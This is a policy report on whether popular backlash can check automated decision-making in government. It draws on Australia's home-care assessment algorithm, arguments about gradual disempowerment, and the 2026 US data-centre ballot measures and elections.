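# Populist Backlash as a Check on AI-Run Government

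## What does it mean for AI to run parts of government?

Public authorities use software to make, or help make, many decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit, who may enter the country and whose tax return an inspector opens. Some of this software is decades old and follows fixed rules, while some is artificial intelligence in the current sense, meaning models that learn patterns from data. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that AI has already entered the executive, the courts and the legislature gradually, largely without the public noticing or agreeing. Voters in many democracies have revolted against rule by experts. Whether a similar revolt could take decisions back from machines depends first on what governments have handed over.

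### The terms

An automated decision system is software, from fixed rules to AI models, that makes or shapes an official decision about a person. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most Canadian federal departments, covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers". It does not cover simple arithmetic. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a program that turns away applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that age is not an automated decision system. Programs that score or classify applicants by criteria that took judgement to design are covered, even if their code is old-fashioned.

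Whether a system counts as AI matters less than one might expect. In *Governing AI Decision-Making*, Mark and Morison (2025) prefer to focus on the point where a system produces an outcome for somebody, partly because there is no agreed definition of AI. They note that the British government declined to define it.

Delegation means handing a task or decision to another agent, here a machine, while keeping formal authority over it. A minister still answers to parliament for the programme, and letters may still carry an official's name. Albania went further, at least in appearance, when it gave an AI system the title of minister in 2025. Officials can keep formal authority long after they stop using it, so describing a task as delegated does little to show who is in control.

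Technocracy is rule by people chosen for their expertise rather than elected; an independent central bank is the usual example. Automated government resembles it, since someone with technical training decides which criteria a system uses and how much each one counts. Global Observatory's *Political Machines* uses the sociologist Aneesh Aneesh's word "algocracy", meaning rule by algorithms, and stresses the influence of the contractors who build and maintain the systems. One difference from technocracy is that a legislature can summon a central banker, but not an algorithm, and ask for reasons.

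Populism is politics that sets a rightful people against a self-serving elite and claims to speak for the people, though scholars dispute this definition. Some treat populism as a set of ideas, roughly as defined here. Others treat it as a strategy, in which a leader builds direct support among followers who belong to no strong party or union, and still others as a style of speech and performance. The choice of definition affects who counts as a populist. Families who march against one faulty algorithm may have no leader and no quarrel with elites in general, and under most definitions they are not populists.

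They would still be part of a backlash, which here means organised public opposition that seeks to reverse a change already made or under way. Mark and Morison use "AI Backlash" more loosely, to describe the years around 2020 when investment fell, scientists signed open letters and regulators drafted ambitious laws. They consider that episode a temporary dip. A fall in venture funding is not a backlash in this report's sense, because nobody organised it to undo anything.

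### One claim, five degrees of delegation

Suppose a woman of 82 applies to her government for paid help at home.

At the lowest degree of automation, software gathers a claimant's medical letters and earlier assessments on one screen, and an official reads them and decides. The official can explain the decision, because the reasons are the official's own, and can change it the same afternoon if the claimant brings a new letter from her doctor. The software still has some influence. The Government of Canada counts data matching and machine-written summaries as partial automation, which is sensible because an official who reads only the summary never learns what the software left out.

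The software may then recommend an outcome, such as a modest package of four hours a week. The official can still refuse the recommendation and give reasons for the final decision, but can explain the recommendation itself only if the software shows the grounds for it. The official formally keeps the power to change the outcome, but Davy, a lecturer in public policy, points out in *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* that in practice people tend to defer to computer outputs because they look neutral. GCcollab's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation*, a Canadian consultation paper, concedes that the line between recommending a decision and making one "is not clear".

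In other cases, the software's decision stands unless an official objects, so an official who does nothing approves the software's figure of four hours a week. Someone who passes dozens of such cases a day has formed no reasons about most of them and would have to reopen the file to explain a decision properly. The official can change the result if the job allows the time and objecting carries no penalty.

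When the software decides alone, no official has formed a reason for the decision, so somebody has to reconstruct one from the code and the data. The woman can get the result changed only by asking for a review afterwards. The 2023 version of the Canadian directive lets software decide alone where the impact is little or moderate, but requires a human to make the final decision where it is high. Australia's federal complaints investigator, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, examined automatic cancellations of jobseekers' payments in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The fault was that the law had changed but the system had not. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) puts the number of unlawful cancellations at 964 between April 2022 and July 2024.

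Software's role is greatest when it helps write the eligibility rules. An analyst might ask a model which features of past applicants best predict a need for care, and a ministry might then turn the answer into criteria. The analyst and the model's builders can explain, perhaps imperfectly, why the rule takes that form. But only the ministry or the legislature can change it, not the official at the desk or an appeal body that checks whether somebody applied the rule correctly. So the woman may be granted every procedural right and still be found ineligible under a criterion that no person chose.

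Safeguards are weaker at this degree of AI involvement. The Canadian directive covers systems that generate their own criteria for sorting individual claims, but not software that supports policy decisions. For that software, the Government of Canada only suggests voluntary compliance.

### A worked case: home care in Australia

Since November 2025 the Australian government has used the Integrated Assessment Tool to determine how much funded home care an older person receives. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal files released under freedom-of-information law, shows how it works. An assessor interviews the applicant and enters answers, using up to 11 clinical tests where they apply. An algorithm then processes the answers in three layers: what the person can physically and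 mentally do, how far existing help meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make a case harder than others like it. The last layer consists of regression equations, formulas that weight each factor according to patterns in earlier data. The result is one of eight funding levels.

An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision. But in talking points from late 2025, the department told assessors that they must accept the level the algorithm produces for ongoing home support, and that the law allows the delegate to approve no other. Assessors may set the algorithm's outcome aside only to recommend something else, such as end-of-life care, short-term restorative care or a place in a residential home. The tool therefore sits at two points on the scale, because it decides unless an official objects when those alternatives are available, but in effect decides the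 level of ongoing home support alone, even though one person collects the answers and another signs. A second algorithm, which ranks applicants by urgency, also decides alone in effect. The Ombudsman found that assessors have no legal authority to replace the system's decisions, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

The tool is also a mild example of machines helping to write rules. The department collected 22,002 assessments in a 2023 pilot to refine its classification system, so statistical patterns in those cases helped shape the criteria that now bind everyone. The consultancy Taylor Fry, which reviewed the pilot data for the department, treated the option of keeping a human in charge of the final funding decision as an important condition of its opinion. It did not review whether the system would perform well enough to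 remove that human, but the department still removed the human's discretion.

The department argues that the algorithm is needed because people with similar needs should receive similar funding, wherever they live and whoever assesses them. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, says that the previous system allocated A$4 billion incorrectly. He also told parliament that the algorithm "relies on assessors documenting their advice" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). That is accurate, but it does not address the complaint that assessors have no authority to correct the result, even though their inputs influence it. At a Senate inquiry, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for, in that case (The Medical Republic, *What are human assessors good for*).

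Applicants can ask the department for a review within 28 days. *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* (Liao) reports 989 requests by early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of the last financial year under the old system. Of the 606 requests finalised, reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed 132. Most of the rest were withdrawn or failed for lack of legal standing. These figures do not give an error rate for the tool, because people who ask for a review are not typical applicants, and the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were right.

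The department has since added an escalation route for complex cases, in which assessors can revise what goes into the system but the algorithm still determines funding. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* reports that a Senate committee wants to go further and has recommended that parliament change the law to let clinicians override the result.

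### Why a claimant cannot see the reasons

The simplest source of opacity is secrecy, when people who know how a system works refuse to disclose it. Mark and Morison cite the French family-benefits agency, which at first refused to release its welfare-scoring code, saying this would "give fraudsters the keys". Australia's published Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers of the home-care algorithm but omit the regression equations.

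Technical complexity is a separate obstacle. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, may combine millions of numbers in ways its builders cannot summarize in a sentence. Rules-based systems can become unwieldy too. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) user guide* (2026) is more than 400 pages long and is written for the people who operate the tool.

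The remaining source is that no official knows the case. A department could publish all its code and a claimant might still find nobody who could explain her result. The jobseekers whose payments stopped automatically were in that position. Home-care applicants have at least met an assessor, but that assessor cannot change the level. Officials higher up may also lack knowledge. *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, in Orange City Life, quotes the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who wrote that the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework" that it had created.

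A very simple formula can be as opaque to a claimant as a neural network, because she may get the same letter from either. In a hypothetical example, a program sets a woman's funding level by multiplying her mobility score by 3 and her memory score by 2, adding the two, and subtracting 4 if relatives help her. Level 4 funding starts at 22 points. She scores 6 for mobility and 3 for memory, which makes 24, but her daughter visits on Sundays, so the total drops to 20 and she gets Level 3. The letter she receives gives only the level. To contest it, she would have to know that the Sunday visits lowered her total by 4 points and that the threshold is 22, and she knows neither.

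The formula is easier to audit than the neural network, but only for people who have access to its specification. They can find the 4 points in a minute and ask whether a Sunday visit really counts as care. An auditor of the neural network might have to change the inputs one at a time and watch what happens to the output.

This explains an apparent contradiction in the Australian case. In October 2025 an official wrote in an internal email that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it "is not a black box model". A year later the Ombudsman called the tool a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. The official meant the type of mathematics, while the Ombudsman meant what the public could see. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, and the Ombudsman welcomed it but could not yet say whether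 outside experts would be able to reproduce a result from it. The department has also insisted to reporters that the tool is not AI, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*, but the label makes no difference to the applicant.

Each kind of opacity needs its own remedy. Publication addresses secrecy, and expert testing addresses much of the complexity, but neither brings back an official who knows the case and has the power to act on it.

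### How common is this?

Much of the documented use is lower on the scale than Australian home care. UNDP's *AI for the next generation of public services* (2025) describes governments in Asia and the Pacific that already use AI to process applications and support officials' decisions, which is mostly retrieval and recommendation. Britain's welfare department uses a machine-learning model to assess risk in benefit claims. A risk score is a recommendation so long as an official really decides how to act on it. In a 2024 survey by Britain's National Audit Office, which Mark and Morison cite, 37 per cent of the 87 public bodies that replied were using AI and about 70 per cent were piloting or planning it. Some governments are cutting staff as they automate. The US federal agency for buildings and purchasing plans to automate a million work hours a year after losing nearly 40 per cent of its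 workforce, according to the Independent Media Institute's *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here* (2026).

These figures count organisations and hours, not how many decisions fall at each degree. Official registers are little help. Mark and Morison report that the public register in the Netherlands lists only 5 per cent of the AI systems that government bodies say they have.

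## Why might popular revolt be a check, and what would it have to achieve?

Voters can remove a government without knowing which software it runs, so an incomplete register does not leave them powerless. But removing a government does not by itself give them control over what its software decides. A check is a power that can stop or correct those who govern, so a protest outside a ministry is not a check if the ministry carries on as before.

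Some researchers expect the public's power over the state to fade as AI takes over the state's work. The opposing view is that voters will still hold formal authority and politicians will still want their votes.

### Why governments respond to people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sets out the pessimistic hypothesis that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. Companies, officials and voters could each hand over a little more work because a machine did it better or more cheaply. Together, those choices could leave people with very little say, even if no machine ever seized power.

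Governments respond to people partly because people vote, and partly because governments need them to earn taxable wages, staff offices, serve in the army and obey most laws without being forced to. Even a dictator needs people to staff the secret police. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter even more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a state without it. They draw on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers' reliance on their subjects pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs willing soldiers has a reason to grant them rights.

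AI could weaken this dependence first and the vote afterwards. If AI systems produced most of a country's output, much of its tax revenue would come from their profits. The government would then lose less money when its citizens were badly educated or out of work, and it would risk less by ignoring them or restricting their rights. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." Elections might still be held on schedule, but the winners might rely on AI systems to advise them which laws to pass, draft those laws and explain what existing law means. Voters would then still choose the politicians but have less influence over the decisions.

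This argument is about a possible future economy, and nobody has observed a state funded mainly by AI profits. According to The Intelligence Curse, an essay that makes a similar case, taxes on all companies provided an average of 11.5 per cent of government revenue in 2022 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

### The comparison with oil states

The nearest thing to evidence comes from rentier states, which get most of their income from a resource such as oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who pay no tax participate less in politics, while the ruler can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. If AI profits worked like oil revenue, rich democracies might gradually become more like these states.

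Rentier states differ a great deal, though. The Intelligence Curse quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per person (slightly above 8,000 dollars between 1995 and 2014), and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) repeats the rentier argument without assuming that mass unemployment is inevitable, but it also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child mortality.

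Eibl and Hertog's explanation for the difference involves revolt. They found that some autocrats built welfare states when they faced a credible threat of an uprising, and that this fits most of the Gulf monarchies, especially Oman. So fear of the public seems to have restrained rulers who had little need for the public's taxes. The Intelligence Curse replies that such rulers can always return to repression, and that better surveillance and armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. The risk of a return to repression applies to any concession a ruler makes under pressure, and the claim about surveillance and drones is a forecast.

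Norway is a different kind of exception. It had been a stable democracy with a competent civil service for decades before it found oil, and its oil wealth has gone largely to the public. The Intelligence Curse also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after they discovered oil, but that states that were already fairly democratic did not. This is moderately good news for existing democracies if AI profits resemble oil. The resemblance is imperfect, since an oil state still needs human clerks and police officers, and a heavily automated state might need far fewer.

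### Soldiers, police and protesters

Security forces tie a government to its people in two ways, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If a government badly mistreats the population its soldiers come from, those soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse orders. Automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken both restraints, and a government with good enough AI might predict and prevent unrest before protests could exert any pressure.

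Duvenaud expects that people without jobs would have more time to protest, and Wiblin pointed out that they would also have AI to help them organise. That sounds like more political power, but Duvenaud replied that governments would restrict protest because it had become so effective. He argued that a state can tolerate roadblocks when most people have to be at work, but not when 30 or 40 per cent of them are free all day. A government that no longer needs people to travel to work also has less reason to let them move around freely.

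The argument is coherent, but it depends on AI far more capable than the systems that now assess benefit claims. The governments using those systems still rely on taxes from working people and on human police. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect popular pressure to weaken in future, but little reason to think it has already failed.

### What voters would still have

The main reply is that people with formal power tend to keep it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues this on the assumption that AI is aligned, meaning roughly that it serves the people it works for. Leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn that they were about to lose control and would have strong reason to prevent it. It also argues that a gradual problem, unlike a sudden coup, leaves time to study it and respond. But it concedes that a small number of capital owners,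 executives and officials might end up with power while everyone else lost theirs. The argument is therefore much less reassuring for ordinary voters than for political leaders.

Voters can punish the people responsible for an algorithm without understanding it or getting good advice about it, and politicians who expect punishment may change course quickly. In 2025 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026, as anger grew over data centres, which house AI computers, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for new ones. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (2026) that he still lost that November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium on building them. Survey researchers conclude in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) that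 Democrats now have electoral incentives to regulate AI. These voters were angrier about buildings, water and electricity bills than about automated decisions, so the episode is evidence of little beyond how fast politicians can change course.

Duvenaud expects such politicians to run as "pro-human", win, and then find no workable way to slow automation, partly because rival companies and states would press ahead. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that countries with free elections have always tolerated great inequalities of private wealth and power, so there is no reason to expect voters to control AI companies.

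Both objections have some force against a plan to restrain the whole AI industry, but less against a demand that one ministry stop using one program, which may only require changing a rule or ending a contract. The main disagreement is over whether voters' formal authority would survive once governments no longer needed people for anything else, and evidence from existing states cannot settle this. Voters clearly have authority over the systems now in use, but exercising it is difficult.

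### Six steps from harm to repair

The 82-year-old woman in the earlier example asks for help at home, and a computer system grants her four hours a week. For a backlash to change how the state decides cases like hers, people must notice the harm, trace it to the system, mobilise, win over those with authority, stop the system, and perform the task another way.

The harm can be hard to notice. She knows that four hours is too little, but she doesn't know that a neighbour with the same needs gets eight. A harm spread thinly over thousands of homes can also look like ordinary bad luck. Australia's automatic cancellations of jobseekers' payments went on unlawfully for more than two years.

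She then has to connect the harm to the software. Her letter does not explain the result, so she may blame the assessor, her doctor or a tight budget. If enough people blame the assessors, the government may retrain them and leave the software unchanged.

Mobilising means that people like her must find each other and act together, which is a lot to ask of people who can barely leave the house. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes a scenario in which they never manage it. Citizens who face automated welfare decisions retreat into resignation or scattered acts of resistance, while officials treat demands for openness as attacks on their authority. Trust in the state decays without any movement forming. The scenario is hypothetical, but it is a useful reminder that anger does not organise itself. (AI systems might also calm or redirect that anger.)

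The campaigners must next persuade somebody who can legally change the outcome, such as a minister, a court or a majority in parliament. Sympathy from others can help, but it is not enough. For example, Australian senators recommended a human override for home care, but their recommendation could not create one.

An automated system may keep running even after an order to stop it. After Abbott's announcement in Texas, the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some data-centre permits, and the state then shut down its automatic permit system, according to Nazzaro and Frazin. Reversal here means withdrawing an automated system or its decisions, so a governor's promise does not count.

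The last step is to do the program's work some other way. If the ministry switches the program off, new applications will still arrive, and somebody has to decide how many hours each person gets. That takes administrative competence, meaning the staff, skills, records and routines a government needs to do a task itself. A ministry that automated years ago may have lost these, and the woman gains nothing from a victory if nobody is left to decide her case. *The Undemocratic Dilemma* similarly argues that independent expert bodies do work that democracies need, so abolishing them would probably make many people worse off.

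### Two referendums

In a revolt against technocratic rule in July 2015, 61 per cent of Greek voters rejected the terms that the European Commission, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund had proposed for further loans. Eight days later, with the banks closed and money running out, the government that had campaigned for a No accepted a new programme of austerity. The voters had their government's support but still could not change the policy, because the lenders controlled the money.

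Britain's 2016 vote to leave the European Union changed policy, though the country did not leave until January 2020. European institutions had negotiated Britain's trade agreements since the 1970s, so the government had to recruit and train its own negotiators.

### Why a chain of likely steps can still fail

Suppose that each of the six steps has an 80 per cent chance of success, and that success at one has no bearing on the next. The chance that all six succeed is

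0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.26,

or about 26 per cent. A backlash that is likely to pass every single step will therefore fail about three times in four. For an even chance overall, each step would need to succeed about 89 per cent of the time. One weak step does great damage too: if five steps stay at 80 per cent and the sixth falls to 20, the total drops below 7 per cent. Nobody has measured these chances for real systems, and the 80 per cent is purely for illustration.

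The assumption of independence is also wrong, and it can mislead in either direction. Some harms are obvious, affect many people at once and have a clear culprit, so people who notice them can also easily trace them and mobilise. If half of all cases are of this kind and succeed at each step 95 per cent of the time, while the other half are obscure and succeed 65 per cent of the time, the average at each step is still 80 per cent. But the obvious cases get through all six steps about 74 per cent of the time and the obscure ones about 8 per cent, which raises the overall success rate from 26 to 41 per cent. Most of the successes would come from the obvious cases, and anyone who judged popular power by famous victories would overestimate it.

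Success at one step can also make another harder. A furious campaign might force a minister to switch a system off within days, before the ministry has hired people to do its work. If the first five steps each keep an 80 per cent chance of success but this haste cuts the sixth to 40 per cent, the chance of achieving all six is 13 per cent.

A movement can also try again, at the next election or in another court. If two attempts were independent and each had a 26 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 46 per cent. In practice, the odds after a failed first attempt may be better, because the campaigners have learned something and gained allies, or worse, because they are exhausted and the ministry has lost another few years of staff.

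If Kulveit and colleagues are right about the future, the state would need its people less, which would weaken popular revolt as a check in several ways at once. The state would have less reason to give way to them, more means to prevent protest, and fewer staff who could take the work back from AI.

### Revolts against experts and revolts against AI

During the Brexit campaign, the justice secretary, Michael Gove, said that people in Britain had "had enough of experts". *AI will drive the societies of the future. Will the governed consent?*, a 2019 World Economic Forum opinion piece, quotes him and predicts that rebellions against experts will probably accelerate as AI shapes policy, because people will find the decisions even harder to follow. Anger may well grow as the piece predicts, but past revolts against experts had help from inside, because experts are people and some of them disagree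 with their employers.

An official who thinks a policy unlawful can leak the documents. Software keeps records, perhaps better ones than any official, but a person with access must decide to look at them and pass them on. Australians know what the health department told home-care assessors because the department had to write instructions for them and later released the files. Without assessors, it would not have needed to write those instructions.

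Officials can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues stress that laws are applied through human judgement, which gives the public some protection from the worst orders. They also see why a government might want to replace its officials with AI. AI systems, provided the government really controls them, do not take bribes, build up their own followings or defy a minister on grounds of conscience. A ministry that automates to prevent corruption may therefore also lose the officials who would refuse to carry out such orders.

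When something goes wrong, a parliamentary committee can summon an official, ask when she first knew, and compare her answer with a colleague's. According to research summarised in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), rule by officials and rule by AI both promise efficient decisions based on evidence, but AI can make those decisions harder to understand, question and hold to account. A chatbot can produce an explanation on request, but it may be fluent without accurately describing what caused the decision.

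Finally, experts have rivals. A government that loses faith in its economists can appoint others, and the opposition can bring its own to a hearing. AI systems could have rivals too, and *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. But a rival system would need the ministry's data and rules before it could show that four hours should have been eight.

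In some respects, software is an easier target than human officials. It has no trade union, pension rights or press admirers to protect it. An auditor can test it repeatedly on the same case, which would not work with a human assessor, and the automated decision systems now in use do not resist when someone with authority turns them off. People still work around these systems, including programmers, contractors and caseworkers, and they can leak, refuse and testify much as officials always could. Australian home-care assessors, for example, see what the tool gives the people they interview. If software took over the interviews, hardly anyone but the applicants would see individual results.

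## Are voters turning against AI, and against its use in government?

A minister who wants to be re-elected has reason to worry about an algorithm once enough voters do. The US elections of 3 November 2026, for Congress and many state and local offices, were a partial test of whether enough voters are worried. Campaign debate about AI was mainly about data centres, and the industry did very badly in the elections.

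### The ballot measures

Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other totals differ, though the industry won exactly one measure in every count. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that found 44 successful restrictions, and WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* cites a tally of 47 measures, of which the industry lost 44 and won one, with two undecided. The trackers probably disagree about what counts as a data-centre measure, since some votes concerned rezoning or battery storage.

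That victory came in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. According to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*, residents voted against requiring public hearings before the town approved very large industrial projects, but they did not vote to approve a data centre.

The successful measures ranged from permanent bans to short pauses. The local results below come from early or unofficial counts. Ohio's election boards had until 24 November to certify theirs, but the margins were far too wide for certification to matter much. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), Common Dreams' *Big Tech and AI Data Centers Take Walloping* and The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) supply most of the remaining information.

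| Place | What voters decided | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trenton, Ohio | Ban on data centres over 25 megawatts | 80% in favour | WVXU |
| Sunbury, Ohio | Ban on data centres over 25 megawatts, where Amazon planned a $2 billion site | 79% in favour | WVXU, Common Dreams |
| Granville, Ohio | Ban on all data centres | Over 82% in favour | Common Dreams |
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban within city limits, and recall of three city commissioners who had approved a Meta project | Ban passed two to one; all three recalled | WOWO |
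| Wilmington, Ohio | Four zoning changes to allow data centres | About 80% against each | WOWO |
| A community in Kansas | Ten-year ban on centres that use over 100,000 gallons of water a day | Passed | The New Republic |
| A community in Maine | 180-day pause | Passed | Talking Points Memo |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Mandatory hearings on large projects | Rejected | Engadget |

Every data-centre measure on the ballot that day was local, and no state's voters banned data centres, though the headline in The New Republic might suggest otherwise. A statewide proposal in Ohio did not qualify for the ballot. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that most Americans had no such measure on their ballots. The places that did were often ones where a developer had already arrived and neighbours had already organised, so their 80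 per cent majorities are a poor guide to opinion across the country.

The measures also leave much unaffected. Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction will largely go ahead, WVXU reports, and state law often protects approvals that a developer already holds. The National Law Review advises owners that existing data centres may now command higher rents because fewer competitors will open. The measures also don't affect a program that decides welfare claims, since a ministry's software can run on computers installed years ago.

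### Texas, Ohio and the money

In Ohio, which Donald Trump had carried in three presidential elections, the Democrat Sherrod Brown took a Senate seat from the Republican Jon Husted by 50 per cent to 45.1. Brown's advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers". Ohio also elected a Democratic governor, Amy Acton, who had backed a statewide moratorium.

In two upsets in Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott, and the Democrat James Talarico beat the state's attorney general, Ken Paxton, for an open Senate seat. Both Republicans had abruptly turned against data centres as anger over them grew. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager who now runs an AI safety group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that Abbott might have done better if he had taken a tougher stand earlier. He doubted it would have won Abbott the election, given the size of the defeat.

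Pro-AI super PACs, which can spend without limit as long as they stay independent of candidates, struggled to turn their spending into victories, according to the summary of *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that the biggest recipient of such money, the Republican senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, received $4.5 million and lost to an opponent whose advertisements called her "Data Center Darline". Democratic-aligned campaigns and groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centres.

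A few well-known defeats don't show how often industry-backed candidates win, though. Donors often put money into close races, where many candidates lose, and some AI firms gave to both parties in Ohio. A proper record would list every candidate the industry backed, including those who won safe seats. It would also have to account for the $140 million, which makes it hard to describe the result as a victory of the people over money.

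### How much of this was about AI?

In an NBC News exit poll reported by Nazzaro and Frazin, 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most crucial issue. These are large numbers for a subject that few campaigns had raised two years earlier, but they do not measure how many votes the issue changed.

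In the NBC poll, 56 of every 100 voters called data centres a crucial or major issue, but the poll doesn't show how many votes the issue changed. Suppose 35 of those 56 had always planned to vote Democratic, and another 18 disliked data centres but voted Republican anyway. The issue would then have changed at most three votes. The poll result would be the same if half of the 56 had switched parties over data centres. The 18 are hypothetical, but CBS found that most Republicans also opposed a data centre near their homes, and that Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party.

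However, three votes in a hundred can be enough to decide an election. Brown beat Husted by 4.9 points, so the race would have been a tie if about 2.5 of every 100 voters had stayed with Husted instead of choosing Brown. Data centres could therefore have decided the Ohio seat by changing very few votes. It is also possible that they changed none, and that petrol prices and the president's unpopularity caused the whole shift to Brown. An exit poll can't show which explanation is right.

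Newsweek tried a different approach. It had scored every member of Congress from AI sceptic to AI booster, and it found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election were boosters. So were two of the five defeated Republican senators. (Newsweek gives the Senate share as 60 per cent, which works only if one adds Graham, who took the money but is not among the named boosters.)

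The comparison leaves out the Republicans who kept their seats. If 87 per cent of them were boosters too, then 13 out of 15 is what one would expect. Newsweek also scored congressional Republicans at 3.64 out of 5 on support for data centres and Democrats at 1.97, so any swing against Republicans, for any reason, will remove many supporters of data centres. A fairer test would compare Republicans in similarly marginal seats who took different positions on AI.

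In an August survey of 1,000 adults, reported by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, people who opposed data centres preferred the local Democrat for the House by 48 per cent to 25. Some association remained after the researchers adjusted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. This is better evidence than a list of defeated candidates, but it does not show whether opposition to data centres led people to prefer Democrats or the reverse. Trump promoted data centres loudly all summer, so people who had turned against him for other reasons might have turned against data centres too.

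Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology policy group Chamber of Progress, said that calling this an AI election was "just wish-casting" and that voters were judging Trump and the economy. He has an obvious interest in that reading, as the watchdog groups have in the opposite one. AI and the economy also overlap as issues more than either side admits, because many voters treated data centres as an economic issue, specifically one about their electricity bills.

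### What people were angry about

In the August survey, 65 per cent of people opposed a data centre in their community, as did 52 per cent of Republicans. Asked to explain why in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned environmental damage, 15 per cent the effect on their quality of life, such as noise, and 10 per cent utility bills. Another 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry, and one of them wanted AI "better regulated" and proven safe before anyone deployed it on a massive scale.

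Government use of AI is not among the reasons that Talking Points Memo reports. Those reasons add up to 66 per cent, so some answers may have gone unreported, and a few of those may have mentioned welfare algorithms or police software. The question was also about buildings, so people would tend to talk about those. The survey therefore cannot show that Americans are content with automated government, but it does suggest that very few of them connect automated government with what they were voting against.

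Ohio residents made similar complaints to WVXU, about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and officials who kept projects secret. Of all these complaints, the one about secrecy comes closest to being about how government makes decisions, and it concerned human officials. Angela Huffman, who organised the campaign in Upper Sandusky, said she did not oppose AI in general.

Views of AI still matter. CBS News found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good (most voters) opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. Data centres may be the only part of AI that people can protest outside. But general concern about AI predates 2026. *Artificial Debates*, a blog that applies social science to AI, reports that 37 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2021, 52 per cent in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared,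 and 50 per cent in June 2025. On those figures, concern rose early and then stayed about level, but people have since been offered something to vote on.

### The permits that kept coming in Texas

Opponents of data centres did run into automated government once during the campaign, more or less by accident.

On 3 August Governor Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a connection to the Texas grid. No project could move forward until the audit was complete, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Some developers planned to avoid the grid by generating their own power, so on 21 September Abbott told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality, which issues environmental permits, in a letter that it "will issue no permits sought by data center projects" until the audits were done. The Texas Tribune's *Gov.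 Greg Abbott broadens moratorium on data center approvals* (2026) quotes the letter.

Four weeks later two watchdog groups, FracTracker Alliance and Public Citizen, found 35 actions in the commission's public records that had advanced data-centre projects since the letter. The governor's press secretary replied that the state had approved no permits, and the commission also denied issuing any. On 21 October, two days after the groups published their findings, the commission shut down its online filing system. Its spokesman told High Plains Public Radio (*Texas environmental agency shuts down online permit filing system*, 2026) that applicants must now submit physical documents so that staff could check whether a data centre was involved. The commission also suspended at least 17 permits, by Public Citizen's count.

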